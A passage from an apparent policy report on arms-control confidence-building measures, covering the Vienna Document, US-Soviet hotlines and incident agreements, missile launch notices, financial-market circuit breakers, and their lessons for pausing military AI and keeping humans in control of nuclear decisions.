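The CFE Treaty had been failing long before the war. Its members negotiated an updated version in 1999, but NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia suspended the old treaty in 2007. When Russia formally left in 2023, NATO's members considered it unacceptable to keep complying alone (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023). The United States left the Open Skies Treaty after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left a year later.

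Russia has never formally renounced the Vienna Document. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that the Russian delegation wrote on 16 January 2023 that it would not supply that year's data. A Russian diplomat told TASS that Ukraine's military might use the information, which is a reasonable worry for a country at war. Sergei Shoigu, then the defence minister, had already said that verification without trust "becomes a source of intelligence information".

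Fifty states had nevertheless supplied their data by February 2023 (Rosa-Hernández, *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, 2023). Most of the other members still apply the rules, although Armenia and Azerbaijan do so only in part (German Federal Foreign Office, *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 2025). The OSCE also still functions. On 27 November its members, including Russia, agreed by consensus on a budget for 2027 (OSCE, 2026).

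### Did the rules work?

The dates support the sceptical view that the rules worked only while nobody wanted a war. Governments agreed on the strictest measures between 1986 and 1992, when Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and the risk of war was falling anyway. Even in 1984, a much tenser period, the CIA had thought a Soviet attack highly unlikely. Calm in the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that the rules prevented war. Russia later suspended the ceilings before its war with Georgia, used the snap-exercise exception as it moved to seize Crimea, and refused inspections weeks before invading the rest of Ukraine.

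The ceilings also stopped mattering. By 2023 Germany was allowed more than 4,000 tanks but had fewer than 350. Limits that high could keep two alliances from overrunning each other, but they could not protect a single country from a larger neighbour.

Defenders of the rules reply that nobody expected them to stop a determined attacker. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says data from the Vienna Document and a similar exchange gave NATO extra signs of how Russian forces were changing before the invasion. Rosa-Hernández argues that the procedures made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out the build-up publicly. Russia's refusals were also a warning, since a government usually has little to lose by showing four inspectors a harmless exercise.

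Most of the warning about Russia's build-up came from sources other than the Vienna Document. American intelligence agencies were briefing allies by November 2021, and commercial satellite companies were selling pictures of the Russian camps. Governments would probably have known nearly as much without the document. Assembling that many soldiers takes months even without an agreement to slow it down.

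Ukraine's leaders had more than three months between the American warnings and the attack, but they called up reservists only in the last two days. President Zelensky worried publicly about panic and damage to the economy, and officials in Paris and Berlin doubted that Putin would attack. Everyone could see what the Russian army was able to do, but they disagreed about what Putin intended, which is close to what the CIA had predicted in 1984. Britain and the United States did use the time, flying in anti-tank weapons that Ukraine fired in the first days of the war.

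The rules therefore passed two of the three tests for a tempo limit. Rivals agreed to them freely, and inspectors could check them well enough that large violations were hard to hide. They failed the third test because they did not last through a serious confrontation. They were probably most useful in disputes where both governments wanted to avoid war and needed a way to show it. Russia's decision to let the Swiss inspectors in during 2021 may be an example, but it is not known whether Moscow was still undecided about invading or was hiding a plan to do so.

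### Exercises with autonomous systems

Drones do not count towards the Vienna thresholds, so a unit of 300 people could practise launching 5,000 of them without notifying anyone. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary on a statement by Nobel laureates and others about AI and nuclear weapons, suggests extending notice to exercises that involve autonomous systems. States would begin with voluntary announcements, alongside exchanges on their principles for human control and a procedure for incidents involving AI. The OSCE could examine how its existing rules should apply to conventional exercises of this kind, without asking anyone to disclose sensitive nuclear systems.

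Such notice could prevent some accidents. A neighbour that knew where and when a swarm would fly could keep its own automatic defences out of range or have a person approve every shot. This would help reduce the danger Altmann and Sauer describe, that each side's machines react to the other's before anyone understands what has happened.

Notice would do less to guard against surprise attack. The old rules worked because tanks are large and travel by train. Drones fit into ordinary trucks, which Ukraine used to attack Russian bomber bases in June 2025, so an attacker might prepare for weeks without moving anything that would stand out in satellite images. Inspectors also couldn't see whether a drone chooses its own targets, because a software update can change that overnight. A workable rule would have to cover every large drone exercise, whether or not the drones are autonomous, and count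 something visible, such as launch vehicles or aircraft in the air at once.

Changing the Vienna Document requires the consent of all 57 states, and Russia has blocked revisions since 2016. NATO members and their neighbours could avoid this obstacle by voluntarily announcing their own drone exercises now. However, Russia would then learn about those exercises without announcing its own, which are the ones these countries most need to know about.

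## Hotlines, launch notices and incident agreements

Russia stopped applying the Vienna Document in 2022, but it still tells the United States before it tests a long-range missile. The practice comes from a series of agreements that Washington and Moscow made between 1963 and 1989. These agreements are meant to make fewer events look like the start of an attack, and to give each government a way to ask about those that do. They do not slow down missiles, ships or aircraft.

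### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. Both countries had already suggested a direct link. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to disarmament plans that the United States presented in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1962. After the crisis, the two governments took the subject out of multilateral talks and signed the hotline agreement in June 1963.

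The first hotline carried typed messages because typing left less room for mistranslation and gave the reader time to think before answering. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

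In the arms talks that began in 1969, the Soviet side wanted restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, while the Americans preferred exchanges of information. The accidents agreement of September 1971 followed the American preference. It requires each government to immediately report unexplained nuclear incidents and interference with its missile-warning system. Each must also announce any test launch of a missile that will fly beyond its own territory towards the other country, so a Soviet missile that landed in Kamchatka, inside the Soviet Union, needed no notice.

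These duties were easy to neglect. After the training scenario set off the American alarm of November 1979, it was Leonid Brezhnev who wrote to President Carter within a week to complain about the danger.

### Rules for ships and aircraft that meet

In the 1960s the Soviet navy began to operate far from home. Its crews often harassed American ships, and American crews sometimes did the same. Ships bumped each other, and sailors shone lights at the other ship's bridge to blind its officers. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber making low passes near the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. A captain who mistook a mock attack for a real one would have had seconds to decide whether to shoot.

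Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in only two sessions of nine days, according to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and the Soviets accepted general rules of conduct on the understanding that the two navies could return to the question. They signed on 25 May 1972. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through the main rules:

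| Situation | What commanders must do |
|---|---|
| Ships are close together | Stay far enough apart to avoid a collision |
| One ship is watching another | Keep a safe distance and avoid endangering or embarrassing it |
| A carrier is launching or recovering aircraft | Keep well clear |
| The other navy is sailing in formation | Avoid manoeuvres that would hinder it |
| Ships pass each other | Simulate no attacks, launch nothing towards the other ship and keep lights off its bridge |
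| Aircraft fly near ships | Make no mock attacks, perform no aerobatics overhead and drop nothing hazardous |
| Submarines are exercising underwater | Show the international warning signal from the surface ships taking part |

Ships also have to signal what they are doing, so that other captains need not guess why they are behaving oddly. They use the international code and a special table of signals for the two navies. The group IR1, for example, means that a ship is doing oceanographic work. The Federation of American Scientists says that each side normally warns sailors and pilots three to five days before any dangerous activity on the high seas, and sends information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

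Officers from both navies meet every year to review the past year's incidents. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the 1980 meeting went ahead despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing the *Harlan County*, an American landing ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could call this a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans attended but declined the usual lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

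Complaints at these meetings could change behaviour. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them. The US Navy in turn had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

### How many incidents did it prevent?

Pedrozo, citing only a 2009 journal article on China, writes that incidents fell from one hundred to forty a year within two years of the agreement. According to Bogart, Winkler's history, *Incidents at Sea*, lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including Chinese ones. Forty a year would exceed that total in eight years, so either the two counts use different definitions or one of them is wrong.

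Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, and nobody seems to dispute that they declined. The agreement may not be the only cause, because the war in Vietnam had brought the two fleets close together and American forces left in 1973.

The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 is better evidence than the totals. It led to the kind of confrontation the negotiators had in mind, only seventeen months after they signed. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them.

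The agreement does not regulate how submerged submarines follow each other, and American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and 1993. It also sets no fixed distances, which lets pilots argue about what is safe. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* at more than 500 knots in February 2017. Russian officials have kept asking for fixed distances, and the US Navy has kept refusing.

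### Why the navies kept it

The agreement requires neither navy to give up a ship or a weapon. Both sides' crews face the same harassment, so a captain who breaks the rules can expect the same treatment next month. Cameras and radar usually show who came too close. The agreement also renews itself every three years unless one side gives notice, so politicians don't have to vote on it when relations are bad.

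Alberque and colleagues think the agreement lasted because the navies negotiated it and run it themselves, somewhat apart from politics. In its review of Winkler's book, the Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, adds that political tension gave the navies a reason to cooperate. Other countries copied the agreement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such agreements, including the United States.

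The habit of holding yearly reviews has since weakened. Alberque and colleagues name 1994, 2004 and 2014 as years without one, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) adds 2020, when the pandemic prevented a review. The navies met in Moscow in May 2021. The agreement remains in force, but neither navy appears to have announced a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

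### Notices of launches

In 1983 a group in Congress proposed crisis control centres in Washington and Moscow. In September 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up a more modest version, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, where translators and technical experts exchange the notices that treaties require. The centres handle routine messages every week, so the staff are in practice and the equipment is in working order when something unusual happens.

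The launch notification agreement of 31 May 1988 gave the centres one of their main tasks. It closed the gap in the 1971 rules by covering every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The procedure is short:

1. At least 24 hours ahead, the country planning a launch sends the date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land.
2. For a launch at sea it names only a general area, so the submarine can stay hidden.
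3. The notice is valid for four days, which allows for bad weather and technical delays.
4. The other country's warning crews compare any launch they detect with the notice.

The last step also makes the agreement easy to check. Satellites that watch for an attack will detect an unannounced test within minutes. A government could disguise the first missile of an attack as an announced test, but the missile's course would soon reveal the deception if it headed for Washington instead of the named patch of ocean.

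A second agreement, from September 1989, requires two weeks' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. Both agreements outlasted New START. According to Alberque and colleagues, neither side has accused the other of failing to give notice of a launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment to launch notices. Russia warned Washington before firing the Oreshnik at Dnipro in November 2024, although the 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range. By the Kremlin's account, the warning came about thirty minutes ahead. American warning crews would have seen a large ballistic missile rise from Russia during a war, but because of the warning they already knew what it was.

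Launch notices help only with false alarms caused by real launches. Three of the four false alarms described earlier involved no launch. A research rocket caused the fourth in 1995, but the 1988 agreement did not cover that launch.

### Dangerous activities on land and in the air

In June 1989 the two militaries extended the naval agreement's approach to other forces with an agreement on dangerous military activities. It covers units that stray across a border, lasers that could injure people, disruption in areas both sides have marked for special caution, and interference with command networks. It also sets radio frequencies and phrases for units that meet unexpectedly.

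The rule on command networks is the most relevant to nuclear decisions. Commanders who suddenly lose contact with their forces may think an attack has begun, and Perimeter would pass on launch authority only if, among other conditions, it had lost contact with the leadership. But the agreement applies in peacetime, and a state that expects war has strong reasons to jam its enemy's radios.

American and Russian officers later improvised similar rules in Syria, where their aircraft supported different sides. They signed a memorandum on flight safety in October 2015. Russia suspended it in June 2017 but soon resumed using it. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* records that the United States also told Russia where its special forces were, so that Russian aircraft would not bomb them. The risk that either air force would accidentally shoot down the other's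 planes seems to have been enough to make them cooperate.

### The warning centre that was never built

After the 1995 alarm, Washington and Moscow tried to go beyond launch notices. In September 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin promised to share what their warning systems detected, and in June 2000 the two governments agreed to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. There, 16 Americans and 19 Russians would have worked around the clock, with 62 Russian support staff. The centre would have started with launches of the two countries' own long-range missiles and gradually added shorter-range missiles and other countries' launches. Staff would have shared each missile's general type, when and where it was launched, its direction, and when and where it would land.

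A further agreement in December 2000 added advance notice of space launches and many shorter-range missile launches, with confirmation within 48 hours of each launch. Neither agreement took effect in practice. Talks stalled in 2001 over funding, taxes and liability for accidents. President George W. Bush cared more about missile defence, and Russia would not start the new notices while the United States was planning defences in Europe. Brown and Lewis mention that the Obama administration tried to revive the project as a Data Fusion Center. Alberque and colleagues say the two sides gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

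The 1988 agreement needed no new building and revealed little that satellites would not soon detect. The centre needed money, a tax settlement and a continuous flow of data from secret systems, so officials on either side had many chances to delay it. Even if it had opened, it might have closed in the first serious dispute. NATO and Russia built a system for sharing air-traffic data, declared it ready in 2011, and abandoned it after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

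It is also unclear how much a Russian officer would have trusted American data in a crisis, since a US government planning a surprise attack would also have sent data showing no launch. The centre would have been more useful for launches by third countries, which neither Washington nor Moscow would have had much reason to hide.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China opened a presidential hotline in 1998 and agreed that year to hold regular talks on safety at sea. They added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. A caller has to give 48 hours' notice except in an emergency.

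These channels have often failed when the two countries needed them. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days after their emergency landing. American officials tried for hours to get their Chinese counterparts to take a call. In August 2022 China cut off military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following February its defence minister refused to speak to Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Senior contacts resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Austin spoke to his new Chinese counterpart in April 2024, as Robertson (2024) reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*.

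Part of the problem is that the Communist Party controls such contacts closely, so a Chinese officer may lack the authority to answer. The Pentagon also thinks Beijing uses military talks to reward or punish American behaviour. A deeper problem is that the two countries want different things at sea. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail freely around the world, whereas China wants American ships and aircraft to stay away from its coast. Alberque and colleagues suggest China fears that safer encounters would encourage the United States to take more risks there.

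China therefore rejected an agreement modelled on Incidents at Sea, saying it would imply a hostile relationship. On the American side, Pedrozo also opposed one, partly because fishing boats and law-enforcement ships did most of the harassing, and navy-to-navy rules would not bind them. He also thought an agreement would make China's navy seem the equal of America's when it was not, an argument that has weakened as China's fleet has grown. In 2014 the two governments signed a voluntary set of rules much like the 1972 ones. China has refused to apply them in waters it claims in the South China Sea, where many of the dangerous encounters happen.

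The channels between the United States and China are open in late 2026. Before Xi's September visit to Washington, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing ways to improve them. That month China.com, a Chinese news portal, reported the first bilateral talks between the head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, whose area includes Taiwan, and the American commander in the Pacific. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), discussed additional channels. The two governments have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Earlier channels closed during crises, and none of the current arrangements has yet been through one.

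The two countries still notify each other of launches only occasionally. China told Washington and several other governments before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but reportedly gave little notice of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. The next month 41 states, including the United States, called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches (Norway's mission in Geneva, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 states promise to give notice.

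China does exchange launch notices with Russia, under an agreement from 2009 that runs until 2030. Many Chinese missile tests fly towards Russian territory, so Moscow had a particular reason to ask for notice. American tests do not threaten China in this way, and notifying Washington might help American ships and aircraft collect data on Chinese missiles. Beijing would therefore give up some secrecy for little in return. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

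### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan signed their own agreement on missile tests in October 2005. Each must give 72 hours' notice of a five-day period in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border and the line dividing Kashmir, and no test missile may land within 75 kilometres of either. These distances make a permitted test look different from an attack even if the notice goes astray, a safeguard that the US-Russian notices cannot provide.

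The agreement between India and Pakistan to give notice of ballistic missile tests does not cover cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. India did not use its military hotline to warn Pakistan, and did not admit the accident until two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but neither the hotline nor the agreement contributed to its restraint. Officials in both countries have also complained about missing notices of ballistic missile tests.

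When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, the launch notice rules did not slow the missiles and drones, because the rules apply only to tests. The hotline was more useful. On 10 May the Pakistani army's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. American officials had been pressing the two governments to stop, and both had presumably decided to do so by then, but the hotline gave two officers who knew the procedure a quick way to settle the terms.

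The Congressional Research Service says that India and Pakistan still maintain the launch notification agreement, even though India had suspended a much older treaty on sharing river water before the fighting. Neither country publishes its notices, so outsiders cannot tell how fully they have complied since the fighting.

### A message while missiles are in flight

If sensors indicate incoming missiles, an American president would have twelve minutes or less to decide what to do. To check with Moscow in that time, the president would have to send a question, wait for a translation and an answer, and judge whether to believe it. Russia would almost certainly deny attacking, whether or not it was.

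Let *p* be the probability of an attack in the president's mind before the answer arrives, and *d* the chance that an attacker would deny it. An innocent government always denies it. After a denial, the probability becomes

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)}$$

A hotline call can use up several minutes and barely change a president's estimate of the chance that an attack is under way. If that estimate is 50% before the call and attackers lie 95% of the time, a denial lowers it only to about 49%.

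An admission of an accidental launch is more believable, because a government planning an attack would not usually announce that it had lost control of a missile. If a Russian crew fired one by accident, Moscow could say so at once, name the target and report that its other forces were standing down. The United States could check part of this by using its sensors to confirm that no other missiles had followed. The message could give the American president a reason to wait for the impact before deciding how to respond.

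## Trading pauses and speed bumps in financial markets

A hotline call takes minutes, which is too long when machines react to each other in fractions of a second. Financial exchanges have dealt with this problem for years. Trading firms race to react first, and Horowitz expects armed forces to do the same because they fear losing quickly. Regulators have mostly slowed trading rather than restricting the firms' algorithms. Some rules pause trading when prices move too fast, and others add tiny delays so that firms don't profit from being first. Writers on military AI often cite these rules as a model.

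### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. The E-mini is a futures contract that trades electronically in Chicago and follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official inquiry, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company used a program that set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program therefore sold faster when other traders did more business.

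High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells many times a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began trading them with each other. In about 15 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the inquiry's figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Trading volume was high even though few traders wanted to keep what they bought. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

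An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. An auction then set a new starting price, and trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and began to rise.

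The mutual fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, so its departure did not cause the recovery. The pause seems to have given buyers time to return. CME Group, which owns the exchange, reports that E-mini prices stopped falling at the pause, while share prices, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. CME has an interest in praising its own system, and this was a single afternoon, but the comparison is useful because the two markets had moved almost together until then.

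Individual shares fared much worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a cent a share. Many trading firms had programmed their own pauses, which made things worse. According to the regulators' conclusions, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), one firm can withdraw without much effect, but when many do so at once, sellers find almost no buyers.

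Stock exchanges had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30, two minutes before the big sale began.

### Price bands and halts

American regulators first responded with a five-minute pause for any large company's stock that moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this with price bands and tightened the rules for the whole market. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes the current version:

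| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for one stock | The price reaches a limit based on its average over the past five minutes | No trades beyond the limit, and a five-minute pause if the price stays there for 15 seconds |
| Level 1 halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | All stock trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Level 2 halt | A 13% fall | All stock trading stops for 15 minutes |
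| Level 3 halt | A 20% fall | The market closes for the day |

The first two levels apply only before 3:25 p.m. and only once a day each.

Market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, date from 1988, after the Dow lost 22.6% in one day the previous October. Exchanges first used one on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Prices dropped again as soon as the market reopened, and 24 minutes later a second trigger closed it for the day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the industry's conclusion that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of closing for the day may have added to the selling.

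This suspicion is called the magnet effect. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model of it by Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors. An investor who expects a halt risks being stuck with shares while bad news arrives, so some investors sell early. Their selling pushes the price closer to the trigger, which gives others a reason to sell early too. In E-mini data from 2013 to 2020, Chen and his co-authors found that price swings grew at an accelerating rate as the market approached a halt. But a market that has already lost 6% in a day would probably be volatile even without the prospect of a halt.

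In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) found instead that trading became calmer as prices approached the trigger, whether or not high-frequency traders were very active. The result was the same for price limits that the exchange kept secret. If fear of a halt drove the selling, traders should have behaved differently when they knew where the limit was.

The best test of the American rules came in March 2020, when fears about Covid-19 set off four Level 1 halts in ten days. The working group of exchanges, advised by large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed trading and found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March, for example, the index fell 6.07% and then turned back. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' trade body, also found that traders held back just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance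 and Policy, however, thought that price falls had sped up near the trigger. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that traders also bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move and closure for the day after 7%. The market hit both triggers on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities dropped the rule. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two points would lock them in until the next morning. Overall, the evidence suggests that a short halt with a distant trigger does little harm and may help, while the threat of a long halt can start a rush to sell when the market is close to the trigger.

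### Paying to be first

Trading halts deal with emergencies, but firms compete on speed all day. Suppose a trader offers to sell shares at £10.00, and a price change in another market shows that they are now worth £10.01. Two firms see the change at the same moment. The first to reach the exchange buys at the old price and gains a penny a share, and the second gets nothing, even if it is only ten millionths of a second behind. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

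Now suppose that such opportunities are worth £10 million a year in total, and that a faster connection costs £4 million. If both firms are equally fast, each wins half the races. One firm's yearly profit then depends on both firms' choices:

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays slow** | £5 million | £0 |
| **Firm buys speed** | £6 million | £1 million |

Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then earns £1 million, when they could have earned £5 million each by staying slow. Neither gains an advantage, and they will face the same choice next year when someone sells a faster connection.

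The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders but not its own price updates, because if everything were delayed equally, the faster firm would still arrive first. According to the court opinion in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026), incoming orders pass through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Meanwhile, IEX's software monitors other exchanges and updates the prices of offers already waiting on its own. If it takes 300 microseconds to move an offer from £10.00 to £10.01, both firms arrive too late to profit, but if it takes 400, the faster firm could still win. When the update reliably comes first, there is no £10 million prize to win, and so no reason to spend £4 million trying.

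Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a more thorough change. Exchanges now process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Instead, they would collect orders for a period such as a tenth of a second and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at the same price. A firm that is ten microseconds faster benefits only if the news breaks in the last ten microseconds before an auction. The chance of that is

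$$\frac{10}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

In the example, the advantage of speed would shrink from £10 million a year to about £1,000, because both firms' orders would usually enter the same auction, where they have to outbid each other. The price would rise towards £10.01, and most of the gain would go to the seller.

### What the race costs

Ordinary market data show trades and offers but leave out the orders that arrived too late, so researchers could not see the losers of races. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015. They looked for moments when several traders tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same time and some failed.

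The average stock among Britain's 100 largest had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but tiny random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won 82% of them.

The average race was worth only about £2, but the total is large. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs, apart from fees, by 17%. They estimate that races in share trading are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, ranging from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London results.

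Firms that profit from speed have good reason to defend it. Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trader, went to court to stop IEX from extending its delay to options trading, and disputed that latency arbitrage existed in that market. It lost in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026). A regulator had approved the plan, so IEX did not need Citadel's consent. Markets therefore offer little evidence about whether rivals would agree to a limit they were free to refuse.

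### From exchanges to battlefields

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compares financial markets with war. Trading algorithms have caused crashes within minutes, and regulators manage the risk with circuit breakers, but "battlefields lack these fail-safes". Scharre fears that armed machines reacting to each other as quickly could cause a "flash war".

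The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by three writers with military or trading backgrounds, goes further and proposes a treaty that would build a circuit breaker into every military AI system. The breaker would measure escalation by such things as the number of fighters, fronts and types of weapon. If the total rose too quickly, all sides' systems would pause or scale back their attacks but continue surveillance. The paper concedes that war has no central operator to trigger the pause, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold.

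The biggest difficulty in applying trading halts to war is that no operator can stop both sides. During a trading halt, the exchange's computer makes no trades, so nobody can cheat. In a war, each government would have to stop its own weapons and trust the other to do the same. Even American exchanges, which rehearse halts several times a year, did not stop together in March 2020. Staff in Chicago halted futures by hand about a minute after each trigger, once they heard the announcement on a conference call. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. If two drone fleets were fighting, the side that stopped a minute early could lose much of its force.

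Waiting also does far less harm to traders than to armies. A trader who can't exit a position during a halt may lose money, but exchanges can reverse some of the damage by cancelling trades, while a missile strike can't be undone. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from pre-crash levels, and in March 2020 options markets cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts had begun. An army that expected a pause would also have a stronger motive than an investor to act before it began. In August 2006, Israel greatly expanded its ground offensive in Lebanon in the last days before a ceasefire.

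Exchanges also have complete records. The London data carried time stamps from a single clock, accurate to a microsecond, whereas rival armies would each keep their own secret log of who fired first. Even good records do not settle every argument. Writers for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law call high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers of the Flash Crash, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. American prosecutors later partly blamed a London trader who had placed large fake orders.

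Despite these differences, the comparison partly holds. A five-second pause was enough in 2010 because the crash came largely from programs reacting to a temporary shortage of buyers. Halts could not stop a fall based on real news. On 16 March 2020, trading stopped one second after the market opened, and the index still ended the day down 12%. Similarly, a pause might end a fight that two automated defences had started by mistake, but it would not stop a planned invasion. A government could build such a pause into its own weapons, for example by making a drone wait for an officer's approval after a set number of shots, but this would be dangerous if the other side were attacking on purpose.

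IEX's delay also suggests that extra time is most useful when the target can move before the attack arrives. The delay works because it leaves time to reprice a threatened offer before a fast order reaches it. Longer missile flight times similarly give bombers and mobile launchers time to move, but missiles fixed in silos don't benefit in this way.

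## Agreements and proposals on AI and decision time, 2024 to 2026

No outside body can halt armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading, so governments have to set any limit on how fast their military machines act. Since 2024, governments have accepted a few statements about AI and nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and experts have proposed further measures. Most of these measures constrain the AI or improve communication, and very few would slow the pace of military action.

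### The Lima statement

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries, and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). American officials had been asking China and Russia since at least that May to match a promise the United States, Britain and France had already made. It was notable that Beijing agreed to any statement about nuclear weapons, because it had broken off arms control talks with Washington in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

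The Lima sentence constrains AI only in the decision to use nuclear weapons, and leaves its use in warning and briefing to each government's discretion. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further. It committed the United States to keeping a person in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which includes the warning and the briefing as well as the order.

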